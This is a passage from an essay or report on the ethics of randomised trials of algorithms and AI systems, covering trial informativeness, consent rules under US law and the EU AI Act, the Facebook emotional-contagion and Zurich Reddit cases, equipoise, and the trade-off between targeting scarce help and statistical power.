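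A harder case is data that might be useful later for some other purpose. The US Office for Human Research Protections has ruled that researchers cannot make people agree to the storage of leftover samples for unrelated studies as a condition of joining a trial that offers possible medical benefit. Steel and Wendler disagree, arguing that researchers may impose a condition if it helps to meet the ethical requirements of research, which include social value. Their argument permits a requirement to let samples be stored, but not a requirement to wash the researchers' cars.

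An AI company might use the same argument to insist that participants let it train future models on their records. The argument is less convincing here because the public may gain little if the company publishes nothing and improves only its own product. Records can also reveal far more about a person than a blood sample that researchers use once. The company would have a better case if it also let independent researchers use the data.

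### Quick decisions and private results

A partner organisation may need to make a decision before a trial can finish. Suppose a charity has eight weeks to decide whether to renew its contract for an algorithm, and a trial of the algorithm's effect on women's health would take a year. A trial cut down to eight weeks and 200 women would probably be too imprecise to guide the decision. The researchers would do better to report what they can establish in the time, such as whether staff use the system and whether women answer the calls, and to say that its effect on health is unknown. The charity could then renew for a year on condition that it runs the randomised trial during that year. Wilder and Zhou's standards allow this, since they do not require every deployment to be a trial.

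Companies publish few of the many A/B tests they run. A company can defend this by saying that its users benefit directly, because it uses the results to improve the product they already have. That is a fair defence when the test compares two page layouts, because such a test exposes people to almost no risk and would interest few outsiders.

The argument for keeping results private fails when a test concerns people's health, learning or safety. If a company discovers that its tutor lowers exam results and quietly withdraws it, similar products will go on harming the pupils who use them. London and Kimmelman argue that drug companies' choices about which trials to run, and in what order, need an ethical justification even though the companies now make them privately. The same applies to a decision to keep such a result secret. A company can protect its trade secrets and still publish the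 design, the number of participants, the version tested and the estimated effect.

### How often are trials informative?

Hutchinson, Moyer and colleagues (2022), in *The proportion of randomized controlled trials that inform clinical practice*, assessed 125 trials on heart disease, diabetes and lung cancer that began in 2009 or 2010. They ruled out 92 trials in four stages: 35 that did not recruit enough people or finish on time, 9 that did not report results, 18 that no guideline or major review cited, and 30 that had weaknesses in their design. Only 33 (26.4%) passed all four stages. About a third of the 193,839 participants had been in the trials that were ruled out.

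Half of the trials with industry sponsors passed, compared with 6% of the rest. Industry sponsorship is therefore not the main reason trials fail, and Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that public funders and universities may give trials too few resources. The overall figure probably understates the share of informative trials somewhat. Lack of blinding was a common reason for failing the design test, yet one trial that failed the test strongly influenced treatment after heart stents. Many software trials would have trouble passing the same test.

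Most audits of AI trials have examined how fully researchers report them. CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised trials. Its extension CONSORT-AI, published in September 2020 alongside SPIRIT-AI for protocols, adds 14 items about the software. In *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*, Plana, Shung and colleagues (2022) checked 41 trials published by October 2021 against a set of AI criteria. No trial met all of them, and only 11 reported participants' race or ethnicity. In *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 trials published after CONSORT-AI and found that the typical trial complied with 90% of the full checklist.

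| Share of trials that met the item | Plana and colleagues, 41 trials | Martindale and colleagues, 65 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the system's errors | 7% | 77% |
| Handling of poor or missing input data | 7% | 63% |
| Whether others can obtain the system or code | 10% | 42% |

Reporting may have improved, but by less than the table suggests. Many of the 41 trials were published before the checklist existed. Martindale and colleagues also counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial, and counted the item on error analysis as met if the paper gave a reason for not analysing errors.

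Serious gaps remained. Researchers reported the algorithm's version in only 20% of the 65 trials, so readers of the other reports can't tell whether the result applies to the product on sale. They gave access to the full protocol in only 31%, and readers need the protocol to check whether the researchers changed their main outcome. Three of the 52 journals that published the trials required or recommended CONSORT-AI.

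A complete report can still describe an uninformative trial. The median trial in the 2024 review had 186 participants. With 93 people per arm and an outcome that occurs in about half of them, a trial has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 21 percentage points. A difference that large is implausible for most systems.

CONSORT 2025, published that April, replaced the general checklist of 2010. Its 30 items include a new section on open science, under which trial reports should state where readers can find the registration, protocol, analysis plan and data. This addresses the problem of missing protocols, but the item on the algorithm's version is still only in CONSORT-AI.

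The newest audit, *An assessment of the informativeness of clinical trials in digital mental health* (O'Dea, Rooke and colleagues, 2025), covers more than reporting. It assessed 152 trials that began between 2017 and 2023 against 17 indicators. The trials tested tools such as web programs and wearables, not all of which use AI. On average they met about nine indicators, and only eight trials (5.3%) met all 17. Nearly all named clear outcomes, but only 42.8% specified how they would monitor safety, 29.6% planned to give stakeholders timely access to results, and 16.4% explained clearly during consent how they would monitor and act on participants' data.

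These percentages describe what the researchers had made public, which may be less than what they did. For half of the trials, the only document available was the registry entry, and some had probably not finished. Even so, if a trial's safety plan is not public, outsiders can't check that it exists. An earlier survey by the same team is also discouraging, because 80% of the 25 experts did not consider better trial quality an essential priority.

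### From principles to thresholds

Two recent studies examined how the seven requirements of Emanuel and colleagues apply to AI. For *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials*, Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people involved in trials of AI that screens for diabetic eye disease. The interviewees thought the requirements still applied but found some hard to put into practice. It is unclear what a new AI system should be compared with, because usual care varies so much between clinics and may already include another AI system. The interviewees were also unsure whether patients should share in the benefits when developers use their images to improve a product. An ophthalmologist at a nonprofit organisation objected to the assumption that a trial has to cost $40 million, which would leave poorer countries unable to afford good evidence.

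In *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026) sought agreement among 14 American experts using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers successive surveys and sees a summary of the earlier answers. The case was an AI system that screens diabetic children's eyes without a specialist checking its output. The panel split over whether evaluating AI differs much from evaluating other medical interventions. It agreed on nine recommendations, including comparing the system with existing care, testing for bias before deployment, and checking whether patients with a positive result can get treatment. Consensus required 80% agreement, which meant eight of the ten people who completed the second survey.

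One panellist asked whether it is acceptable for researchers to "just sit back and watch" to learn how many children with a positive screening result go on to see an eye doctor. Any screening trial may face this problem, because a team that books every appointment protects the children but no longer learns what would happen in an ordinary clinic. The panellist suggested waiting for a reasonable period and then making appointments for those who had not gone. If the researchers fix that period in the protocol and count attendance when it ends, they can measure the outcome and still help every child. The period has to be short enough that the delay does not endanger anyone's sight.

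Sullivan (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous Clinical AI*, welcomes the recommendations but argues that they leave the decisive choices to investigators. Sullivan wants protocols to state in advance how large a difference in performance between groups is unacceptable and what will follow, such as changing the model, restricting its use or not deploying it. Clinics should document before enrolment that they have room for the patients the system will refer, and the budget should show who pays for their care. Nichol and colleagues also ask investigators to define an unacceptable difference in the analysis plan, so the two positions overlap on this point. Sullivan adds that independent reviewers should be able to check whether a trial met its conditions, instead of inferring this after a favourable result is known.

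A threshold works only if the trial has enough cases to test it. Suppose a protocol bars deployment if the system detects fewer than 80% of cases in any ethnic group, and one group includes 20 children with the disease. A system with a true detection rate of 70% in that group has a 24% chance of finding at least 16 of the 20 and passing. With 100 affected children, the chance falls below 2%. Researchers therefore have to set a minimum number of cases for each group as well as the threshold, and specify in the protocol what happens if they cannot recruit that many.

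## When must people be asked before they are randomised?

Researchers can wrong people by enrolling them in a trial without asking, even if the trial produces useful knowledge. Informed consent is a person's free agreement to take part in research after learning what it involves. Most drug trials require it from every patient. In trials of algorithms, it is often unclear whose consent researchers need, and sometimes asking would spoil the result.

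### Who is a participant?

When a doctor uses a decision support system, the software advises her, but her patient bears the result. *The Ottawa Statement* (2012), a set of 15 recommendations on the ethics of cluster-randomised trials, had to deal with this problem because such trials often assign whole hospitals to an intervention aimed at staff. Under its definition, a person is a participant if at least one of these is true:

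1. She is the intended recipient of the intervention or of the comparison.
2. Researchers deliberately change her environment.
3. They deal with her directly to collect data about her.
4. They obtain identifiable private information about her.

In a trial that gives some hospitals a prompt about antibiotics, the doctors are clearly participants. The patients are too if researchers phone them or take their names from the records. If the hospital hands over only anonymous figures, whether a patient is a participant depends on whether she is an intended recipient of the prompt. It makes more sense to count her as a participant, because the prompt recommends a particular drug for her and the researchers designed the trial to change her treatment. One could argue that only the doctor is a recipient, since the doctor can ignore the prompt and still owes the patient independent judgement, but that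 argument fits a lecture on antibiotics better than a recommendation for a particular patient. Whether the trial can go ahead without her consent is a separate question.

In *Informed consent in cluster randomised trials*, Nix, Goldstein and colleagues argue that consent requirements should depend on whom the intervention reaches, not on which unit researchers randomise. They propose identifying the participants, listing what the study exposes each of them to, and deciding separately for each exposure whether to waive consent. In a trial like the Kenyan one, a patient might see a clinical officer who has the tool, receive phone calls from research assistants and have her notes read by physicians. Researchers can easily ask her permission for the calls, even if an ethics committee lets them study the notes without it.

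Under the Ottawa Statement, a gatekeeper such as a hospital director can give permission on behalf of the institution, but cannot consent for the patients or anyone else in it. Clinicians also need a real chance to refuse, and refusing may be difficult if their employer is running the trial.

Asking patients to take part after their hospital has been randomised can bias the comparison. Suppose an AI tool has no effect on readmission, and each arm has 1,000 patients, 400 with a 10% risk of readmission and 600 with a 20% risk. All the patients in the comparison arm agree to take part, but in the AI arm half of the higher-risk patients refuse because they distrust AI. The readmission rate among those who agree is 16% in the comparison arm and 14.3% in the AI arm, so the tool appears to help. Researchers can reduce the risk of bias by having someone who does not know the assignment recruit patients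 and give the same explanation in both arms.

### When American rules allow a waiver

In the United States, the main rules on research with people are known as the Common Rule. The revised version, in HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018) (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services), has applied to new studies since January 2019. An institutional review board, the American name for a research ethics committee, may waive consent if it finds that:

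1. The research involves no more than minimal risk.
2. Researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
3. If it uses identifiable information, they could not practicably do it with anonymous information.
4. The waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare.
5. Researchers will give participants relevant information afterwards where appropriate.

The third condition is the newest, and Diné College's *Waiver of Informed Consent* (2024) still lists the other four, from the earlier version, along with a separate waiver for emergency research. SACHRP, the committee that advises HHS, stresses in *Informed Consent and Waiver of Consent* that consent is the default and the waiver is for cases where asking would be inappropriate. A team cannot meet the second condition merely by pointing out that asking takes time and money.

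Minimal risk means risk no greater than that of daily life or a routine examination. A patient with sepsis is in great danger whether or not she is in a trial, so the relevant risk is what the trial adds. An alert may add appreciable risk even though doctors can ignore it. In the first kidney-alert trial, deaths nearly doubled at two hospitals, though possibly by chance.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may also regulate medical software. Its *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) introduced a similar waiver for minimal-risk studies.

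Trials of allocation policies may qualify for a more lenient waiver of consent. According to Columbia University's *Waiver or Alteration of the Elements of Consent*, this waiver covers studies of public benefit programmes that state or local officials run or approve, if researchers could not practicably do the study without it. It has no minimal-risk condition. A city could therefore test a model that decides which families get home visits without the families' consent to the trial, even if a wrong decision could do serious harm. This is hard to defend, because families who depend on a public service usually cannot get it anywhere else.

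#### Experiments by companies

The Common Rule covers research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to HHS. If a company pays for its own experiment on its users and the product needs no federal approval, the rule usually does not apply. Some states go further. Maryland, for example, applies the federal requirements to all research on people there.

The rule also defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. This definition gives organisations an incentive to keep their results to themselves. A hospital that compares two alerts only to choose one for itself may call the comparison quality improvement and skip the review, even though its patients face the same risks as in a published trial.

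### Testing before launch in the European Union

Articles 60 and 61 of the European Union's AI Act set a separate consent rule for tests of high-risk systems, such as those that mark exams, screen job applicants or decide who is eligible for benefits. The articles have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*.

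An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had come into force six days earlier. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that it postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. It did not postpone Articles 60 and 61. It also extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices, whose makers must still follow the existing rules on testing them.

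Under the amended AI Act, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company has to send a plan to the national market surveillance authority before it tests a high-risk system on real cases. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. The test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why.

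The company must obtain each subject's consent before she takes part, and give her a dated copy of it. It must explain the purpose, conditions and length of the test, her right to refuse, and how she can ask for the system's decision to be reversed or disregarded. She can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being penalised, and can have her personal data deleted. The company must be able to reverse or disregard any of the system's decisions. It must report serious incidents, suspend the test if it cannot reduce the danger immediately, and is liable for any damage.

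The company must also register the test in an EU database. This is less useful to science than preregistration, because only the authorities can see the entry unless the company agrees to make it public. Entries for tests in policing, migration and border control go into a secure section of the database.

The only exception to consent is for law enforcement tests that asking would prevent. Even then, the test and its outcome must not have any negative effect on the subjects, and the company must delete their data afterwards. This would allow silent running, but hardly a randomised trial in which the police treat some people more severely because of a risk score.

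For vehicles, machinery and certain other products, a new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow such tests. Countries that allow them must require consent, but need not require registration or reversibility. Requiring reversibility would make little sense for actions that cannot be undone, such as a car braking.

#### What the European rules leave open

The EU AI Act defines a "subject" as a person who participates in the test, but doesn't specify whether that means the recruiter who uses a screening tool or the applicant it rejects. The right to have a decision reversed would be of little use if only the recruiter held it, so the applicant is presumably a subject. Recital 141 supports this reading, since it justifies the safeguards by the possible consequences for individuals.

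Unlike the Common Rule, Article 61 has no waiver for minimal risk. A cluster-randomised trial of an unreleased benefits tool would need the consent of every claimant, and each office would need another way to handle the claims of those who refuse.

Deletion can also damage an intention-to-treat analysis. Suppose a screening tool rejects 200 of the 1,000 applicants in its arm, and recruiters reject the same number in the other arm. If 50 of the applicants rejected by the tool withdraw and have their data deleted, its recorded rejection rate falls from 20% to 15.8% (150 of 950). Researchers should at least keep an anonymous count of withdrawals in each arm, so readers can work out how much the withdrawals might have changed the result.

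Article 60 applies only to tests before a system goes on the market or into service, not to trials of a product already on sale. The Act does not apply at all to systems built and used solely for scientific research. Under Article 60, a company that tests an exam-marking system on half of a city's pupils before launch needs consent from the pupils or their legal representatives. If it instead launches the system for all of them, the Act does not require their consent, and the company does not have to meet the main high-risk duties until December 2027.

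### Facebook and the mood of its users

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, published the results in *PNAS* in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one group, the software held back some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for another, it held back some that contained negative words. For two comparison groups, it held back posts at random. The researchers counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

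People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand, and slightly more negative words. People who saw fewer negative posts changed in the opposite direction. The largest effect was 0.02 standard deviations, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 51st. It was statistically significant only because each group had about 155,000 people, giving a standard error of √(2/155,000), or 0.0036. Word counts are also a poor measure of mood, since people may write less cheerfully out of tact when their friends seem sad.

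Kramer and colleagues did not ask Facebook's users before experimenting on them. They argued that users had given informed consent by accepting the data use policy when they opened their accounts. That is not informed consent in any useful sense, because the policy told users nothing about the experiment and gave them no way to decline it while keeping their accounts. Critics also worried about users with depression. The average effect was tiny, though the researchers could not have known that in advance. Even so, if the experiment had seriously harmed one in 10,000 people in the two treated groups, about 30 people would have been harmed.

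In July 2014 *PNAS* published an expression of concern about the paper but did not retract it. The journal noted that Facebook's data collection might not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining consent and letting people opt out. It also accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, had decided that its review board did not need to examine the study because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

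Facebook's defenders made the serious argument that there was no neutral feed to leave alone, because an algorithm already chose which posts people saw. Kramer explained that the company wanted to investigate a common worry that friends' happy posts make readers feel left out. If that worry had been right, the usual feed would have been more harmful than one with fewer happy posts.

### AI comments on a debate forum

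In the University of Zurich case, researchers deceived the people they studied. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers secretly used AI to write more than a thousand comments there, as 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. In some comments, the AI posed as invented people, including a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers also falsely told the AI that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to iAfrica.

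The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They complained to the university and told the forum's users in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but had given the principal investigator a warning. A spokeswoman told The Washington Post (2025) that the project was one of four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation, and that an ethics committee had reviewed it the year before.

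The university said this review could not have stopped the experiment. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers* reports that the committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its decisions were not legally binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

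iAfrica reported that the AI comments in the draft paper were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often users said a comment had changed their view. The comparison was not randomised, because human users chose which posts to answer. The AI's invented experiences may also have persuaded people more than its arguments did. The researchers therefore deceived people for a result that would have been hard to interpret even if they had published it.

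### Do people object to experiments as such?

After the Facebook controversy, some researchers suspected that the public judged experiments more harshly than the policies being compared. Michelle Meyer and colleagues tested this in 2019. Their abstract, which Collins quotes in *Are randomised controlled trials ethical?*, reports 16 studies with 5,873 participants in nine areas, including health care, education and global aid.

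The Nautilus article *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes one of the scenarios Meyer and colleagues asked people to judge, in which a hospital director wants to reduce infections by reminding doctors of safety procedures. She can print the procedures on every doctor's badge, put up posters in every treatment room, or randomly assign patients to doctors with badges or rooms with posters and compare infection rates. In nearly every scenario, people rated the experiment as the least appropriate choice, even when they had no reason to prefer either policy. Meyer and colleagues call this the A/B effect.

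Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that the analysis was wrong. Different people may dislike different policies, and an experiment includes both. Suppose 100 people have these opinions:

| | People | Object to badges for all | Object to posters for all | Object to the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike badges only | 30 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Dislike posters only | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
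| Dislike neither | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

If each person dislikes an experiment comparing two policies as much as the policy they like less, the experiment can get more objections than either policy even though nobody objects to experimenting itself. It gets twice as many when equal numbers of people object to each policy and nobody objects to both. When Dietvorst and colleagues corrected for this effect, the aversion to experiments disappeared in the seven scenarios they tested.

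To settle the matter, researchers need to ask the same person about all three options. *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020), from Meyer's team, reports five preregistered studies that did this with 1,955 participants. Many accepted either policy for everyone and still objected to the experiment. So the effect is real for some people, though the first studies probably exaggerated it. All of this evidence comes from people reading short descriptions. In MASAI, a real trial, hardly any women declined to take part.

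### What does studying people change?

Meyer (2019), in *Objecting to Experiments that Compare Two Unobjectionable Policies or Treatments*, argues that health systems, businesses, schools and governments often have an ethical obligation to experiment, because they control who gets which policy and need to know its effects. The case for experimenting without consent is roughly that people are exposed only to policies the institution could have imposed on them anyway. For example, a hospital may give every doctor a badge, or put a poster in every room, without asking patients. If nobody knows which works better, the same reasoning allows the hospital to use badges for some patients and posters for others. Requiring consent only for the comparison would give the hospital a reason not to find out which works better.

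This argument is convincing for badges and posters, and for many alerts. It fails at the first step for the Zurich study, because nobody may post on a forum posing as invented assault survivors, whether or not the posts are randomised. The Facebook study is harder to judge. The company could have changed everyone's feed without asking, and its users had accepted that an algorithm chose which posts they saw. But they had reason to expect the algorithm to serve their interests, at least roughly, and would probably not have accepted a feed designed to test whether it could make them sadder.

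The opposing view is that being studied changes what people are owed, even when both policies are acceptable. A doctor who chooses a treatment should act for her patient. A researcher also wants to answer a question, and may collect extra data, keep to a protocol or prolong a trial when the patient's interest alone would not justify it. The patient contributes to a project that she might not support. On this view, the hospital should at least give her an explanation, and should ask for her consent if the project could affect her in ways she would care about.

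Random assignment alone is a poor reason to require consent, since a hospital that installs an untested alert everywhere exposes more patients to it, and learns less, than one that tests it in a randomised trial. Consent matters most when researchers add risk, collect sensitive information or impose something that the organisation could not properly impose on everyone. Deception needs a separate justification because it deprives people of the chance to object.

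### When asking would spoil the trial

Sometimes researchers can't ask first. A patient with septic shock may be unconscious. A user who knows that a particular comment comes from an AI will read it differently. A new alert may affect a whole ward, so a patient who refuses cannot avoid it. Each of these problems calls for a different substitute:

| Problem | Possible substitute | What it cannot do |
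|---|---|---|
| Too many people to interview individually | Notice with an easy way to opt out | Protect people who never read the notice |
| Knowing the details would change behaviour | General consent in advance, full explanation afterwards | Undo harm that the study has already caused |
| People are too ill to decide | Consultation with the community, then consent from the patient or family when possible | Show what this patient would have chosen |
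| The system affects a whole ward or office | Notice, and the right to keep one's data out of the study | Let people avoid the system itself |

An opt-out works only if people see it and can use it without losing the service. A short letter or an on-screen message can meet that standard, but a line in the terms and conditions does not. Rethinking Clinical Trials, summarising a talk by Meyer, suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking whether they would help to find out. This may also reduce people's aversion to experiments, because it explains why they are assigned at random.

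Researchers have an interest in believing that asking people would ruin a study, so the claim deserves scrutiny. The Zurich team could have invited forum users to join a study of persuasion in which some commenters might not be who they seemed, with a full explanation at the end. Volunteers would have been more suspicious than usual, but equally so towards AI and human comments. The team could then have randomly assigned each post to receive AI or human comments, which would have given a fairer comparison than the secret experiment did. The result would have applied to wary volunteers instead of ordinary users, but that is a modest loss. Researchers can also ask Facebook users, as they did in the 2020 election experiment on chronological feeds, which enrolled people who had agreed to take part.

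A debriefing after the study should tell people what was false, which arm they were in and how to withdraw their data. This is especially important if the deception may have changed their beliefs. A forum user who changed her mind because of an assault survivor's story needs to know that the survivor did not exist. The researchers should plan the debriefing before the study and send it themselves, so that people do not first learn of the experiment from a moderator or a newspaper.

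Consultation is useful when researchers can't reach individuals in time to ask for consent. For a trial of a risk score in court, they could discuss the design with public defenders and people who have been through bail hearings. They should describe each policy separately as well as the experiment, since someone who objects may dislike the score itself and not the random assignment. If most of those consulted think no court should use the score, asking only about the trial would hide that. Even if those consulted approve of the trial, the defendants have not consented, and their own lawyers may have good reasons to object.

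## Can a trial learn without withholding help from those who need it most?

Consent alone does not make randomisation acceptable. If a doctor knows that one arm of a trial is better, she fails her patient by letting chance send him to the other, even if he agrees to it. Ethicists therefore usually require equipoise, which is real uncertainty among experts about which arm is better for participants. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2026) explains that ethicists at first looked for this uncertainty in the mind of the individual doctor. That made equipoise fragile, because a doctor with a hunch could no longer enrol anyone. In 1987 Benjamin Freedman proposed "clinical equipoise" instead, which requires only that the relevant community of experts be uncertain, so a doctor who prefers one treatment can still enrol patients.

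### Why algorithms strain the idea

If a model detects 95% of cases in stored data, every doctor in a hospital may trust it before anyone has checked whether patients fare better. A strict reading of Freedman's rule would then forbid the trial that could prove the doctors wrong. It is more sensible to let experts' confidence count against a trial only if it rests on evidence about the outcomes that matter to patients. By that standard, most medical algorithms are still in equipoise, however accurate they are.

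Programmes that allocate help raise the opposite problem, because there may be good evidence that the help works. Rental assistance, for example, pays the debts of tenants who face eviction. Phillips and Sullivan (2023), in *Do homelessness prevention programs prevent homelessness?*, randomly offered people at imminent risk of homelessness temporary aid averaging nearly $2,000. The aid reduced homelessness by 3.8 percentage points from a base rate of 4.1%. That would be almost all the homelessness in the group, so the true effect is probably smaller. Even so, few experts would now call the value of such aid an open question, though they could still be uncertain about whom it helps most.

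Heynemann and colleagues discuss what to do in cancer trials when equipoise is doubtful or absent, but the ethical tools they collect apply to other trials too. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody argue that requiring equipoise confuses research with care. They require instead that participants face no excessive risk and understand that they are in an experiment. Søren Holm and colleagues single out "randomisation risk", the risk of being assigned to an arm that experts know or suspect to be worse. They want researchers to explain this risk fully and keep it low enough that a person can reasonably consent to it. Heynemann and colleagues add that researchers should tell people when equipoise is in dispute, and whether they could get the treatment outside the trial.

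This advice helps a patient who can weigh her options more than it helps a tenant about to lose her home, who might agree to almost anything. It also doesn't address who gets the help if the tenant does not.

### What scarcity changes

In many drug trials, researchers could give the drug to everyone in the comparison arm. A programme with 100 places and thousands of eligible people, however, has to turn most of them away with or without a trial. Filling the places by lottery doesn't reduce the number of people helped, but it may move help from people with greater need to people with less.

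How much it moves depends on how the programme previously chose people. Vajiac, Frey and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Eviction-Caused Homelessness through ML-Informed Distribution of Rental Assistance*, studied this choice in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which can help about 100 tenants a month. They trained models on county and state records to predict which tenants facing eviction would use homelessness services within a year. The middle column below gives the average results for different ways of picking 100 tenants. The last column adds the assumption that assistance prevents half of all cases.

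| How the county picks 100 tenants | Would become homeless | Cases prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 20 | 10 |
| Most recent spell of homelessness | 15 | 7.5 |
| Longest wait since an eviction order | 3 | 1.5 |
| Lottery | 2 | 1 |

The third row approximates the county's existing queue, in which tenants phone a helpline and wait their turn. Replacing that queue with a lottery would lose about one case every two months, compared with nine a month if the lottery replaced the model. A lottery is therefore much easier to defend before a programme has a good way of finding people in need, though a county that already has the model's list knows whom the lottery would pass over.

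The last column may be wrong, because nobody has shown that assistance works equally well at every level of risk. Phillips and Sullivan found larger effects for people with a history of homelessness, whom the model tends to pick. But Erin Dalton, who directs the county's human services department, thinks people at very high risk probably need more than money, according to Data-Smart City Solutions' *Data-Driven Models for Eviction Prevention*. If money prevented only 5% of cases among the model's 100 tenants and 90% among everyone else, the lottery would prevent more homelessness than the model. Uncertainty about who benefits is a good reason for a trial, even when everybody agrees that the help works on average.

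Other programmes can also do less good when they send help to people with less need. Díaz, Martínez and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting and Reducing Homelessness in Allegheny County* that American homelessness rose by 40% in eight years while the supply of subsidised housing nearly doubled. They attribute this to who gets the housing, although a national rise could have many causes. According to Allegheny County, most people in its shelters leave on their own within weeks, so giving them priority for housing reduces homelessness less than housing people who would otherwise have long stays.

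### Probabilities instead of a cut-off

A programme can give needier people a better chance of help without making anyone's result certain, instead of using a strict cut-off or an equal lottery. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (Wilder and Welle, 2025) works out how to set those chances. Welle works for the Allegheny County department.

To see what a high chance of help costs statistically, take 100 people with the same level of need, whose outcomes have variance σ². If 90 get help and 10 do not, the difference between the two groups' average outcomes has variance

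σ²/90 + σ²/10 = (σ²/100) × (1/0.9 + 1/0.1)

In general, if each person gets help with probability p, the variance is proportional to 1/p + 1/(1 − p):

| Probability of help, p | 1/p + 1/(1 − p) | People needed, compared with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 4.8 | 1.2 times as many |
| 0.9 | 11.1 | 2.8 times as many |
| 0.99 | 101 | 25 times as many |
| 1 | Infinite | No number is enough |

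Raising the probability from 0.5 to 0.7 costs little. Making help certain destroys the comparison, because nobody with that level of need goes without.

Wilder and Welle choose a probability p(x) of receiving help for each kind of person x, whose need is scored as u(x). Their method minimises the average of 1/p(x) + 1/(1 − p(x)) under two constraints. The average of p(x) must not exceed the share of people the programme can help, and the average of p(x)u(x) must reach a level that the policymaker sets. The resulting probabilities form an S-shaped curve that is low for people with little need, rises steeply around the old cut-off and levels off below 1.

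Here is an invented programme with 1,000 people and 300 places. Without help, 530 of the people would have a crisis.

| Need | People | Crises without help | Places: strict cut-off | Places: lottery | Places: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 240 | 300 | 90 | 240 |
| Medium | 400 | 200 | 0 | 120 | 40 |
| Low | 300 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 20 |
| People reached who would have a crisis | | | 240 | 159 | 218 |

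The mixed design reaches 91% as many people in danger as the strict cut-off does. By the formula, it needs about 2.3 times as many participants as the lottery to estimate the average effect equally well.

When researchers analyse the results, they have to account for people's unequal chances of getting help. If the help did nothing, 73% of those who got it would have a crisis, compared with 45% of the others, because needier people were more likely to get it. Weighting each person by the inverse of their probability of being assigned to their group removes this bias. Researchers know these probabilities exactly because they set them.

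#### How good is the bargain?

Wilder and Welle tested the method on two sets of Allegheny County records. One covered 9,213 people who had been eligible for public housing assistance, and the outcome was at least four emergency department visits in a year. The other covered 76,052 people released from jail, and the outcome was a return to jail within a year. A model predicted the risk of each outcome, and the researchers assumed in turn that the county could help 15%, 30% or 45% of people.

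They conclude that a design can often achieve 90% of the best possible targeting with less than twice the sample of an ordinary trial that helps the same share of people. Across all their settings, the required sample was roughly 1.5 to 3 times that of the ordinary trial. Requiring similar targeting for Black and white people added very little to the variance.

The researchers used data on real people and their risk scores but simulated the effects of help, assuming a programme that cut everyone's risk by a tenth. Other assumptions about the effect gave similar results, but no county ran such a trial as part of the study. The method also treats the need score as accurate, so it will miss people in need if the score does. It also assumes that helping one person doesn't affect another person's outcome.

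Another limit is that the outcomes were common. In the housing group, 54% had frequent emergency visits, and in the other group, 39% returned to jail. Even an equal lottery in the housing group would therefore reach at least 54% as many frequent visitors as a perfect model could. Such high rates make 90% easier to reach. In the rental assistance example, a lottery reaches only a tenth as many people in danger as the model does.

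Suppose 4,000 tenants face eviction, 80 of them would become homeless, and the model can only separate the 100 at highest risk from the rest. To keep 90% of the targeting, the county would give 89 places to the top 100 and spread 11 over the other 3,900. By the variance formula, the trial would then need a sample more than eight times as large as a lottery would, mostly because so few of the 3,900 get help. A finer ranking would reduce this figure, but the trade-off between targeting and sample size is clearly worse when need is rare and concentrated.

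The county could avoid the problem by estimating the effect on high-need people alone, since it has little use for the average effect on 3,900 people it will never help. Wilder and Welle's method can also produce this narrower estimate, and the trial then wastes no places on people with less need.

### Randomising at the margin, in stages or adaptively

A simpler design randomises only near the cut-off. The county could guarantee help to the 50 tenants at highest risk and allocate the other 50 places by lottery among the next 100. This is easy to defend, since risk scores aren't precise enough to establish reliably whether the 100th tenant is at higher risk than the 101st. The trial would show whether help works for tenants near the cut-off, which the county needs to know if it is considering adding or cutting places. It wouldn't measure whether help works for the top 50, and Dalton doubts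 that money is enough for them.

A regression discontinuity design avoids randomisation by comparing people on either side of a strict cut-off. But in Wilder and Welle's simulations, it needed 4 to 10 times the sample of an ordinary trial.

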